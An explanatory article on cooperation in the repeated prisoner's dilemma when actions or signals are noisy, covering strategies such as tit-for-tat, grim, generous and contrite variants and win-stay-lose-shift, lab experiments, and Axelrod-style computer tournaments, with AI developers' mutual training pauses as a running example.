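# Cooperation When Rivals' Actions Are Seen Only Through Noisy Signals

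## The repeated prisoner's dilemma with noisy evidence

Cooperation between rivals often depends on each knowing what the others have done, and the evidence is often poor. In AI development, several leading developers say they want to slow the training of more powerful systems, but their proposals depend on the others joining in, as Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. None of them can see for certain whether the others have stopped. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it expects that it would pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did, and concedes that training runs are easy to conceal. George Stigler analysed the same difficulty in 1964 in cartels, whose members could secretly cut prices. The usual model for such cases is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect monitoring. The players meet repeatedly, and each sees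 a signal that depends on what the other did but is sometimes wrong.

### The game without noise

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner a benefit b. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran this version with 384 volunteers at Harvard. In the treatment most favourable to cooperation, b was 8 points and c was 2, so the benefit-cost ratio b/c was 4. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff.

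| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| Defect | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever the partner does, a player gets 2 more points by defecting, because defecting saves the cost of cooperating. So in a single meeting, two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 0 each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes the sums. Let the game go on after each round with probability δ, the continuation probability. A high δ plays the part of patience, since it makes later rounds count for more. At δ = 7/8, the value in all the Harvard sessions, a game can be expected to last eight rounds. Now suppose the partner plays grim: cooperate until the first observed defection, then defect for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 6 points a round for an expected eight rounds, or 48. Defecting at once brings 8 points and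 nothing afterwards. In general cooperation pays against grim when

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, or equivalently δ ≥ c/b.

The threshold is 1/4 when b/c = 4 and 2/3 when b/c = 1.5. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) gives the same condition in slightly different notation.

Clearing the threshold makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by departing from it alone, but it doesn't guarantee that players will cooperate. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever δ is, because nobody gains by cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless. A player therefore has to guess whether the partner will cooperate, and one who cooperates with a defector loses 2 points in the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure how likely the partner must be to cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice. If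 the partner plays either grim or permanent defection and δ = 7/8, grim is the better choice when the chance of meeting another grim player exceeds 1 in 21 at b/c = 4, or 2 in 7 at b/c = 1.5. Across experiments, this measure seems to be a better explanation of who cooperates than the threshold alone.

### Two kinds of error

The noise level is an error rate ε, the probability that an action or a signal flips to its opposite. It matters whether the action or the signal flips, as an invented example can show. Two developers, North and South, promise each other to keep a certain class of training runs switched off. Each month is a round, in which a developer cooperates by keeping the runs off and defects by running them.

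In one month North's management orders the halt, but a team misses the order and a run continues. This is an implementation error, in which the action carried out differs from the one intended. The run harms South, and if South looks, it sees a real defection. In another month North halts everything, but South's analysts mistake a data centre serving ordinary customers for one training a model. This is a perception error. North kept its promise and harmed nobody, but South thinks it has seen a breach.

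In the main treatments of Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, a computer introduced implementation errors by reversing each intended move with probability 1/8, and points depended on the moves actually carried out. At b/c = 4, two players who both intend to cooperate then expect 5.25 points a round instead of 6, and two who both intend to defect expect 0.75 instead of 0. The immediate gain from choosing to defect shrinks from 2 points to 1.5 because the computer sometimes reverses the choice. Participants saw the move carried out for their partner and were told when their own move had been reversed, but they were never told when their partner's had been, so they had to guess what their partner had intended.

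*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) studies perception errors. The signal about the partner's action was wrong one time in ten. Participants earned points based on their own action and this signal, so their payment could not reveal the partner's true action. A participant who cooperated earned 46 points after a good signal and 8 after a bad one, even if the bad signal was wrong. On average, the payoffs gave a benefit-cost ratio of about 3.8, close to that of the Harvard game.

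Errors may run in only one direction. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), a mathematical study of cooperation through reputation, assumes that people who intend to cooperate sometimes fail, for example because they lack the resources, while people who intend to defect always succeed. This assumption is arguably more natural for North and South, since a side that sets out to defect by running a large training job is unlikely to fail to do so by accident.

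Either kind of error can rule out cooperation in equilibrium as well as lower the payoffs. At b/c = 1.5, δ = 7/8 is well above the 2/3 needed to sustain cooperation without noise. But Fudenberg and colleagues report that when one move in eight goes wrong, permanent defection is the only equilibrium.

### Who sees the signal

Under perfect monitoring, North and South read each other's complete computing logs every month, and the logs are always right. The argument for grim above assumed perfect monitoring.

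Under public monitoring, both developers read the same monthly report from an inspector, which is sometimes wrong. If the inspector falsely accuses North, North knows that South has read the accusation and won't be surprised if South starts training in response. The Harvard experiment also had public monitoring. Both players saw the actual moves exactly, but neither saw the other's intended move, and the actual move served as a shared, imperfect signal of it. Under public monitoring, each player still has private knowledge of its own choices. Letting players use that knowledge alongside the public record enlarges the range of payoffs they can reach in equilibrium, a point that *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) takes from earlier theory.

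Under private monitoring there is no inspector, and North and South each rely on their own informants, whose reports the other side does not see. Suppose South's informant wrongly reports a breach and South starts training in reply. North, which kept its promise and knows nothing of the report, sees what looks like an unprovoked defection. Private monitoring is much harder for theorists to analyze because the players have no common record from which both could tell whether a punishment is under way. Aoyagi and colleagues built all three arrangements around one game with the same expected payoffs, so that only the information differed.

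A signal can produce a false alarm, which is a bad signal about a player who cooperated, or a missed detection, which is a good signal about a player who defected. Experimenters usually give both errors the same probability ε, though a real inspector might be far better at avoiding one than the other. An implementation error, in which a player defects unintentionally, has an effect similar to that of a false alarm, even though the signal of defection is accurate.

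False alarms accumulate quickly. With ε = 0.1, a player who always cooperates has about a 35 percent chance of getting through ten rounds without one. The strength of the evidence from a bad signal also depends on what the observer already believed. If North keeps its promise in nine months out of ten and South's signal is wrong one time in ten, a bad signal is equally likely to be a false alarm or a true report. Two bad signals in a row can be much stronger evidence. Suppose North either keeps the promise in both months or breaks it in both, with the same nine-to-one odds, and the errors are independent. After two bad signals, the probability of a breach is 90 percent.

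### The standard strategies

A strategy specifies a move for every history a player might see. Two properties of a strategy matter most when evidence is noisy. Leniency means not punishing the first bad signal, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after having punished. Fudenberg and colleagues took up leniency after reading participants' descriptions of their own play, in which many reported giving a partner the benefit of the doubt on a first defection.

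| Strategy | Rule | Lenient? | Forgiving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect in every round | – | – |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | Cooperate first, then copy the partner's last observed action | No | Yes |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Play TFT, but let a bad signal pass with some fixed probability | Yes, by chance | Yes |
| Tit-for-two-tats (TF2T) | Defect only after two bad signals in a row | Yes | Yes |
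| Grim | Cooperate until the first observed defection, then defect for good | No | No |
| Grim with two strikes | Defect for good after two consecutive rounds with a defection | Yes | No |
| Grim with three strikes | Defect for good after three consecutive rounds with a defection | Yes | No |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | Cooperate if both players made the same move last round, otherwise defect | No | Only after mutual defection |

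Always defect ignores signals, so neither property applies to it. TFT and grim are both forms of strict reciprocity because they answer every bad signal with defection. They differ only in what they do next. The grim strategies with strikes tolerate some bad signals at first but never return to cooperation once they start defecting, which is why it is useful to keep the two properties separate. In the Harvard study, all the grim variants also counted a player's own defections, including accidental ones.

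Under win-stay-lose-shift, a player repeats a move that has just earned a high payoff and changes one that has not. Many evolutionary theorists admire the strategy, but it requires a player to cooperate immediately after both sides have defected, which Fudenberg and colleagues conjectured most people would find counterintuitive.

### An endless game in a ninety-minute session

Experimenters can't run a game forever, but players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. In the standard solution, which Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan found in 1978, a random draw after every round continues the game with probability δ and otherwise ends it. A participant who cares only about expected earnings values this game the same as an endless stream of payments discounted by δ. Aoyagi and colleagues set δ at 0.9, and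 their games lasted from 1 to 37 rounds. When a game ends, participants start a new one with someone else. They usually play about ten games in a session, because people need several to learn the incentives.

Dal Bó and Fréchette argue that cooperation unravels from a last possible moment only if participants give further play a probability of exactly zero at that moment. They are answering sceptics who say that such a moment must exist because nobody believes a laboratory session could go on indefinitely. The evidence supports Dal Bó and Fréchette. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, participants cooperated less in fixed-length control games than in randomly ended games of the same expected length. Participants also estimate game length fairly well. When asked how long games with δ = 3/4 would last, they guessed 3.81 rounds on average, against a true figure of 4. Still,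 the δ that participants believe may differ somewhat from the one in the instructions, so comparisons between treatments are more reliable than any test that needs δ exactly. Other designs exist, such as a fixed run of rounds with shrinking payoffs before the random draws begin, and *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory* compares four of them.

### Reading strategies from moves

A participant's move rarely identifies the strategy behind it. If two people cooperate in every round, each could be playing tit-for-tat, grim or unconditional cooperation. Noise helps researchers tell these strategies apart because the errors let them see how people respond to a defection.

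Most work on noisy games uses Dal Bó and Fréchette's strategy frequency estimation method. The researcher lists candidate strategies (Fudenberg and colleagues used 20, Aoyagi and colleagues 15) and assumes that each participant follows one of them throughout, apart from occasional slips. Suppose a participant cooperates, sees a defection, cooperates again, sees a second defection and then defects. TF2T prescribes these three moves. TFT prescribes defection in the second round, so it fits only if the participant slipped there. With a slip rate of 10 percent, the sequence has a probability of about 0.73 under TF2T and 0.08 under TFT. Grim with two strikes fits as well as TF2T, and only later rounds in which the partner cooperates again could distinguish them.

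The computer does this for every participant i and every strategy s, which gives a likelihood Lᵢ(s) for the participant's whole record. It then looks for the slip rate and the population shares p(s) that maximise

Σᵢ ln [ Σₛ p(s) · Lᵢ(s) ].

The resulting shares estimate the fraction of participants who used each strategy. In the four main Harvard treatments, the fitted slip rates are roughly 9 to 12 percent of choices, so participants strayed from the strategies attributed to them nearly as often as the computer reversed their moves.

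The method recovered the right shares from simulated players, and its estimates broadly agree with what participants choose when experimenters ask them to specify a strategy outright. Its main weakness is that it considers only the strategies on its list, so if a popular strategy is missing, its share goes to whichever listed strategy most resembles it. The method may also miss strategies that fewer than about 5 percent of participants use. Games of eight rounds are too short to distinguish a long punishment from a permanent one, so some participants counted as grim may have been willing to forgive eventually.

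Strategies that randomise also make leniency harder to interpret. In simulations by Fudenberg and colleagues, the standard procedure misidentified generous tit-for-tat as a rule of defecting only after three defections in a row. When they extended the procedure to allow for randomising, most of the leniency in their data still seemed to come from longer memory rather than from chance, though they regard that test as only a first step.

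## Why strict reciprocity breaks down when signals are noisy

When every signal is accurate, two TFT players cooperate in every round, and so do two grim players. They never carry out the punishment they threaten, so its severity does not reduce their payoffs. Once errors occur, a player who answers every bad signal with defection will sooner or later punish a partner who meant to cooperate. How much the pair then loses depends on whether and how the punishment ends. Two TFT players keep taking turns punishing each other, while two grim players defect forever.

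### How one mistake echoes

Suppose North and South both play tit-for-tat, and in March a team at North misses the order to halt its runs. In April South copies that defection, while North copies South's March cooperation and keeps its runs off. In May North copies South's April defection, and South copies North's April cooperation. Each side then continues to defect every other month, each time in response to a real defection by the other the month before. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019), in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, call this a death spiral.

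Only another error can stop the alternating defections. If the side due to defect cooperates by accident, both sides cooperate that month and cooperation resumes. If the side due to cooperate defects by accident instead, both sides defect and keep defecting until a third error.

Retaliating isn't even in South's interest. In the Harvard game with b/c = 4, δ = 7/8 and no further errors, South can expect 48 points from April onwards if it lets the March defection pass. If it retaliates, it alternates between 8 points and −2, for an expected total of about 27. In the terms of Sigmund's *The Calculus of Selfishness* (2010), TFT is not a best reply to itself, because the best answer to a TFT partner's stray defection is to cooperate.

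### The slide to 50 percent

The damage from repeated errors is easy to calculate. Let xₜ be the probability that a player cooperates in round t when two TFT players each carry out the wrong move with probability ε. Both intend to cooperate in round 1, so x₁ = 1 − ε. After that, a player cooperates either by correctly copying a cooperation or by botching the copy of a defection:

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε)xₜ + ε(1 − xₜ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)xₜ.

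If xₜ is 1/2, it stays there. Otherwise its distance from 1/2 shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε each round, which gives

xₜ = 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ/2.

Under strict reciprocity, each move copies the rival's previous move, in a chain going back to round 1. A move is cooperation if the chain contains an even number of errors. In a long chain, odd and even numbers of errors are equally likely, so a move is as likely to be defection as cooperation.

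At the Harvard error rate of 1/8, the probability of cooperation is 88 percent in round 1, 66 percent in round 4 and 55 percent in round 8. At ε = 0.01 the decline is much slower, taking about 34 rounds to halve the excess over 50 percent, but the end point is the same. The four possible combinations of moves become equally common, so two TFT players eventually earn what two players tossing coins would earn, as Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) point out in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*. Molander (1985) had already concluded in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that TFT does drastically worse at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

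That conclusion holds only if the game is long. If δ = 7/8 and ε = 0.01, most games end before the first error, and a TFT pair would cooperate in about 93 percent of all rounds played. If ε rises to 1/8, the figure falls to 64 percent. The loss of cooperation depends on how many errors the players should expect over the whole relationship, so a very low error rate does little to protect cooperation between rivals who will watch each other for decades.

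Perception errors do the same harm one round later, because players always carry out the first move as intended. Errors that only turn cooperation into defection, the more likely kind for North and South, are worse because no accident can bring a TFT pair back from mutual defection. The probability of cooperation in round t is then (1 − ε)ᵗ, which falls to 37 percent by round 100 at ε = 0.01 and eventually approaches zero.

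### Grim after a false alarm

Grim produces no echo, because the first bad signal ends cooperation for good. Take the public monitoring game of Aoyagi and colleagues, with error rate ε. Measure payoffs so that full cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. Two grim players cooperate in the current round. With probability (1 − ε)² both signals are good and they face the same prospects again. With probability ε(2 − ε) at least one is bad and they earn nothing more. Their average payoff per round, V, therefore satisfies

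V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − ε)²V, so V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δε(2 − ε)).

At the experiment's values, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.369. The players lose almost two thirds of the payoff from full cooperation, although neither ever chooses to cheat. A false alarm occurs in 19 percent of rounds, so the pair cooperates in only about 3.7 of the ten rounds a game is expected to last.

Greater patience (a higher δ) makes the loss larger, although it can only help when signals are accurate. With ε = 0.01, two grim players keep 85 percent of the value of cooperation at δ = 0.9 but only 34 percent at δ = 0.99, because a longer game leaves more time for a false alarm and more rounds without cooperation after one.

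Grim remains an equilibrium at the experiment's payoffs, so neither player gains by defecting. But its threat is far stronger than it needs to be, which wastes gains from cooperation. Aoyagi and colleagues note that the players would do better to start punishing only with a small probability after a bad signal. In their game, defecting brings an immediate gain of 5/14 of the value of a round of full cooperation. If a lottery that both players can see decides whether a round with a bad signal triggers permanent defection, a chance of slightly over 6 percent is enough to deter cheating, and the pair keeps about 91 percent of the value of full cooperation.

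### How much forgiveness a player can afford

Generous TFT applies the same idea to tit-for-tat. Let q be the probability that the player lets a bad signal pass. If the partner cooperated with probability x in the last round, the player now intends to cooperate with probability x + (1 − x)q. Allowing for implementation errors, the next value of x is

ε + (1 − 2ε)[x + (1 − x)q].

Setting this equal to x gives the long-run rate of cooperation between two such players:

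[ε + (1 − 2ε)q] / [1 − (1 − 2ε)(1 − q)].

The cooperation rate is 50 percent with q = 0, which is the TFT result, and about 97 percent with q = 1/3 and ε = 0.01. At q = 1/3, each retaliation has a one-in-three chance of not happening, so an echo of retaliation usually ends within a few rounds. The rate is also about 97 percent when errors can only turn cooperation into defection, the case in which strict TFT ends with no cooperation at all. At the much higher error rate of 1/8, the same q gives 75 percent, and the maximum possible is 87.5 percent.

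The formula rises with q, which might suggest forgiving everything. The limit comes from the partner's incentives. Suppose South plays generous TFT and North is deciding whether to cooperate this month. Cooperating costs North c. Its only effect on South is to raise the probability that South cooperates next month from q to 1, which is worth b(1 − q) to North. If errors are rare and the game is long, cooperation pays only when

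b(1 − q) ≥ c, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − c/b.

Molander found that a player can forgive defections up to a certain rate without risking exploitation, and Nowak and Sigmund arrived at the same rate in 1992. In the Harvard game at b/c = 4, this maximum is 3/4. If a player forgives nine defections in ten, a permanent defector gets 7.2 points a round on average, more than the 6 points from mutual cooperation. If the player forgives only one in three (q = 1/3), the defector gets 2.7. At b/c = 1.5, the maximum is 1/3. It is also 1/3 for the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that many simulations use, which is why generous TFT so often appears in the literature as a rule that forgives one defection in three.

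Sigmund shows that in a population that forgives less than the ceiling of 1 − c/b, newcomers who cooperate more do better than the residents. If the population forgives more than that, every less cooperative newcomer does better, including one who always defects. At exactly 1 − c/b, a partner earns the same whatever it does, which gives it no positive reason to cooperate, so a cautious player would presumably stay somewhat below the ceiling.

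Noise and impatience both lower the ceiling. Cooperating raises the probability of a good signal by only 1 − 2ε, and the reward arrives only if the game continues, so the condition becomes

q ≤ 1 − c/[δb(1 − 2ε)].

For the Harvard game with ε = 1/8, the ceiling at b/c = 4 drops from 0.75 to about 0.62. At b/c = 1.5 it is slightly below zero, so even strict TFT, which forgives nothing, responds too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile. This fits the result that permanent defection is the only equilibrium there. So as errors become more frequent, players have more to forgive and can afford to forgive less of it. (When signals are private, Kayaba and colleagues show, two generous TFT players are in equilibrium only if q is exactly at this ceiling.)

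Strict TFT can still help cooperation get started among defectors. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations, which began with a random mixture of strategies, players close to permanent defection did best at first. Generous players could not have displaced these defectors on their own, and generous TFT took over only after players close to strict TFT had displaced them.

### Contrition

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list two other ways to deal with errors: contrition and win-stay-lose-shift, which they call Pavlov. Both restore cooperation by a fixed rule rather than by forgiving at random.

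A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistake. Contrite TFT, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, tracks each player's standing. Both players start in good standing, and each cooperates unless provoked, meaning that it is in good standing and its partner is not. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. If North defects by accident, it loses its good standing, so it cooperates the next month while South retaliates. South keeps its good standing because it was provoked, and North regains its own by cooperating. Both cooperate the month after.

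The table shows the moves each rule produces when there is one error, either an accident or a misreading. Each cell lists North's move first (C for cooperate, D for defect). In the "accident" rows, North defects unintentionally in March. In the "misreading" rows, both cooperate in March, but South thinks it saw North defect.

| Rule and error | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT, accident | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
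| TFT, misreading | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Contrite TFT, accident | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Contrite TFT, misreading | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, accident | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |
| Win-stay-lose-shift, misreading | C, C | C, D | D, D | C, C |

Contrite TFT handles implementation errors very well. Two contrite players cooperate about 98 percent of the time at ε = 0.01 and 80 percent at ε = 1/8, slightly more than two generous TFT players with q = 1/3. A permanent defector can exploit a contrite player only in the first round and when the contrite player occasionally cooperates by mistake. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, a population of contrite players is evolutionarily stable when implementation errors are rare, meaning that no small group of newcomers can do better by playing differently. In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated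 prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd (1989) reached a similar result for a modified TFT, but permanent defection was also evolutionarily stable.

Contrition does not help when a signal is misread. Because South misread the signal in March, it believes its April defection was justified. North knows that it kept its promise, so it sees an unprovoked attack and answers in May. South, which thinks the matter was settled in April, now sees a fresh offence. The two sides alternate defections just as they would under TFT, because neither side thinks it has anything to be contrite about. *Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of rivals with conflicting accounts of their shared past, argues that a similar deadlock in politics rules out apology when each side thinks the other owes it one.

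Contrite players also need a complete record. After a long run of mutual defection, recent moves alone don't show who is in the wrong, because that depends on who defected first. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* (2020) describes a newer rule that needs a memory of only two rounds. A player normally follows TFT but, after defecting by mistake, does the opposite of what the partner last did until cooperation returns. Two such players are cooperating again three rounds after the error, and the rule does not expose them to exploitation. But, like contrite players, they must recognise their own mistakes.

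### Win-stay-lose-shift

Win-stay-lose-shift depends only on whether the two moves matched, so neither player has to know who made the mistake. After an accidental defection the moves differ, so both players defect in the next round. Those moves match, so both go back to cooperating. A misread signal takes one round longer to correct, as the table shows, because the moves don't actually differ until South defects by mistake. The long-run rate of cooperation is 97 percent at ε = 0.01 and 71 percent at ε = 1/8 for either kind of error.

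The single round of mutual defection is also the only punishment for deliberate cheating, which makes it a mild deterrent. A player who defects on purpose gets b now and nothing in the next round, after which cooperation resumes, while a player who cooperates gets b − c in both rounds. With rare errors, cheating is therefore worse than cooperating only if δ(b − c) > c. In a long game, this means b must be more than twice c. The Harvard game easily meets this condition at b/c = 4 but doesn't meet it at b/c = 1.5.

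Permanent defectors do well against win-stay-lose-shift. A player using the rule defects after being exploited, then cooperates again after both have defected, so it incurs the cost c every second round and gets nothing in return. A few win-stay-lose-shift players therefore cannot establish themselves among defectors unless stricter players have first reduced the defectors' numbers. Against someone who always cooperates, a win-stay-lose-shift player who defects by accident earns the highest payoff in the game, and so keeps defecting until another error occurs. Two parties trying to keep an agreement would hardly want this, but in an evolving population it stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and making room for defectors. The evolutionary simulations in Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) allowed for such effects, and the rule did better there than TFT.

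The correction also depends on the players moving at the same time. If North and South take turns, one mistake leaves both repeating a cycle of two defections and one cooperation, and on average they earn half the value of full cooperation. Sigmund calculated that the next error has only a one-in-three chance of ending the cycle. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) compares simultaneous and alternating games among strategies based only on the previous round. When players take turns and make errors, every stable cooperative strategy must include some randomness, such as cooperating with a certain probability after both have defected.

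Boerlijst and colleagues also built a more cautious version of win-stay-lose-shift, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. It recovers from accidents and from misread signals. Because its punishment lasts longer, it needs a benefit-cost ratio of only 1.5 in a long game, down from 2. A permanent defector can still exploit it in every third round.

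## Computer tournaments with noise

The calculations so far matched each strategy against a copy of itself or against one known opponent. A player who doesn't know how the partner will behave needs a rule that works against many kinds of partner. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod set up computer tournaments to look for one. In a round-robin tournament, each contestant submits a program that plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other program and usually against a copy of itself. The program with the highest average score wins, even if it doesn't outscore any individual opponent. Without noise, TFT can never outscore an opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has.

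The winner depends on which other programs enter. Axelrod's first tournament, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), had 14 entries plus a program that moved at random. Eight entries were "nice", meaning never the first to defect, and they cooperated with one another almost throughout, so their ranking depended on their scores against the other programs. Against a program by Leslie Downing, TFT earned 597 points, while the program that finished third overall earned 158. When Rapoport, Seale and Colman recalculated the results for the eight nice programs alone in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), TFT tied for last place.

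For the second tournament, Axelrod sent out an analysis of the first and received 62 entries from six countries. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 5 while the cooperator got 0. No errors occurred. TFT won again, averaging 434.7 points a game to the runner-up's 433.9. Unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned 453. Scores against five of the 63 programs (the 62 entries plus a random one) explained 96 percent of the variation in overall scores.

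### Early tournaments with errors

Axelrod also reran the first tournament with a 1 percent chance that a player would misperceive the other's choice. To his surprise, TFT still came first. A 200-move game would have had about four misperceptions, any of which could start or end a cycle of retaliation. Axelrod explained that many of the other programs were less forgiving, so they recovered from trouble less often.

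Axelrod's payoffs probably helped TFT as well, because they penalise strict reciprocity rather lightly. Two players who take turns defecting get 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5, so they keep three quarters of the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. In the Harvard game at b/c = 4, they would lose half of that gain.

TFT did less well when errors were more common. Au and Nau (2006) report in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* that TFT finished sixth out of 21 when Donninger reran Axelrod's second tournament in 1986 with a 10 percent chance of misperception. Both the error rate and the field differed from those in Axelrod's own rerun, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the decline was due to noise.

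Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a tournament to find strategies that cope with noise. Tit for tat (TFT) performed rather poorly. Generous strategies, which they defined as those that cooperated more than their partners did, were quite effective.

The sociologist Peter Kollock came to a similar conclusion in 1993 from simulations in which players could misperceive one another's contributions. He compared strategies to ways of keeping accounts of favours. A player with strict accounts expects the partner to match every favour, while one with relaxed accounts lets the partner fall somewhat behind before responding. *Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996), a comment on his work, describes Kollock as challenging Axelrod with the claim that a generous, forgiving strategy does better than strict reciprocity when the chance of misperception is more than trivial.

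Wu and Axelrod found that generous TFT was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, but that contrite TFT restored cooperation even faster when the other players had adapted.

The table shows why the partners' own adaptation matters. It gives the row player's long-run points per round in the Harvard game at b/c = 4, assuming that one move in ten goes wrong and that generous TFT does not punish a third of bad signals.

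| | Against TFT | Against generous TFT | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 3.00 | 4.49 | 0.44 |
| Generous TFT | 4.02 | 4.71 | −0.04 |
| Always defect | 1.24 | 3.16 | 0.60 |

A generous player earns less than its TFT partner when the two meet, but a full point more than a second TFT player would earn in its place. In a large field of TFT players and permanent defectors, a newcomer therefore does better with generous TFT than with strict TFT unless defectors make up more than about 68 percent of the field. If the TFT players are already generous, this threshold falls to about 32 percent, because those players already end most echoes of retaliation. The newcomer's own generosity then gains little and still loses points against defectors.

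### A program that looks for accidents

The 2005 Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Competition had a noisy category with implementation errors in 10 percent of moves. Neither player could tell whether the other's move was an error. Thirty-six participants submitted 157 programs, the organiser added eight, and all the programs played five round-robins of 200-move games.

The programs that took first and second place relied on collusion. Each participant could enter up to 20 programs, and three participants entered teams of one "master" and 19 "slaves". Team members recognized one another by a prearranged series of opening moves. The master then defected while the slaves cooperated with it, and the slaves defected against everyone outside the team. The two top-placed masters had average scores of 433.8 and 414.1 per game, but the averages across all members of their teams were 379.9 and 351.7.

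Au and Nau's Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) came third with 408.0 and did not rely on helpers. By their analysis, it would have won if teams had been limited to ten programs. DBS builds a set of rules that predict the other player's next move from the last round, starting from the assumption that the opponent plays TFT. Once the opponent has followed a rule consistently, DBS treats that rule as certain. If a move then breaks the rule, DBS keeps the rule and monitors the next few moves. If the unexpected behaviour stops, DBS treats it as noise. If it continues, DBS treats it as a change of strategy and starts learning new rules. To choose its own move, DBS calculates which course would earn the most over the next 60 rounds against an opponent who follows the current rules.

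The next table shows how often each outcome occurred when DBS, TFT and TF2T played the 105 programs outside the teams. The last column gives the average score per game against the whole field.

| Program | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the program defected | Both defected | Score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, best version | 54% | 15% | 13% | 19% | 408.0 (3rd) |
| TF2T | 55% | 20% | 11% | 14% | 388.4 (30th) |
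| TFT | 33% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 388.2 (33rd) |

TF2T achieved far more mutual cooperation than TFT but scored almost the same. TFT earned the 5-point payoff more often, because retaliating during an echo scores well under these rules. TF2T also gained little from being lenient with the 60 team programs, most of which defected against outsiders. DBS cooperated with its partners about as often as TF2T did and lost fewer points to those that defected.

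Another of Au and Nau's entries suggests that accident detection mattered. This program learned the opponent's strategy and had a forgiveness rule, but could not identify accidents. It placed around 30th in three of the runs and around 70th in the other two, while all nine versions of DBS finished in the top 25.

DBS's tolerance of apparent accidents makes it slow to respond when an opponent really does turn hostile. Au and Nau think this delay loses only a few points, whereas cooperation is hard to rebuild once it breaks down. The method also needs opponents whose behaviour is mostly predictable, because it can identify a move as a possible accident only if the move differs from what it predicted.

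Inferring an opponent's intentions from error-prone moves may work less well if everyone does it. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, tested a program that does this. It had a consistent advantage against conditional cooperators. But when both players inferred intentions and there was enough noise, their beliefs about each other deteriorated together and cooperation collapsed.

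### Axelrod's second tournament, rerun with noise

For decades nobody could check how much the result of Axelrod's second tournament depended on chance. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code for all 63 programs running on modern computers with minimal changes. They ran the tournament 25,000 times because some of the programs make random choices.

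TFT won 63 percent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, third in the original tournament, won 31 percent, so with different random draws Axelrod might well have announced another winner. Borufsen's program plays much like TFT but can escape both alternating and mutual defection. Every 25 moves it checks the opponent's record and switches to defection if the opponent seems to be moving at random or defecting most of the time. Most other programs finished close to their original ranks. Among the leaders, Danny Champion's program changed rank the most, falling from second to twelfth, possibly because the surviving code contained a bug that Knight and colleagues had to correct.

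The field suited TFT because the entrants knew it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, programs cooperated in 75 percent of moves. Knight and colleagues tried adding every possible combination of one to four programs from a modern library of 209. TFT still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time, depending on how many they added.

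Knight and colleagues then gave every move of the original 63 programs a 1 percent chance of going wrong, or about three errors in a game of average length. Mean cooperation fell from 75 to 65 percent, and TFT lost first place. The new winner cooperated in 61 percent of moves, slightly below the field's average, while TFT cooperated in 70 percent. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of TFT. Programs that cooperated less than their partners tended to do better, the opposite of what Bendor and colleagues had found. Knight and colleagues consider the test somewhat unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would probably have added error correction if the rules had mentioned noise.

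### Large fields and trained programs

Knight and colleagues combined the old entries with the modern library, for a field of 272 programs. Without noise, most of the leading programs had been trained by computer rather than designed by hand. Training repeatedly adjusts a program, such as a lookup table or a small neural network, and keeps the versions that score well against a set of opponents. The trained programs cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Borufsen's program, in 16th place, was the best of the original entries, ahead of TFT.

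Noise helped some of the old programs. The best original entry came fifth when 1 percent of moves went wrong and third at 5 percent. Knight and colleagues suggest that some of the more elaborate entries were too complicated for the cooperative field of the original tournament, but had features that became useful once there were errors.

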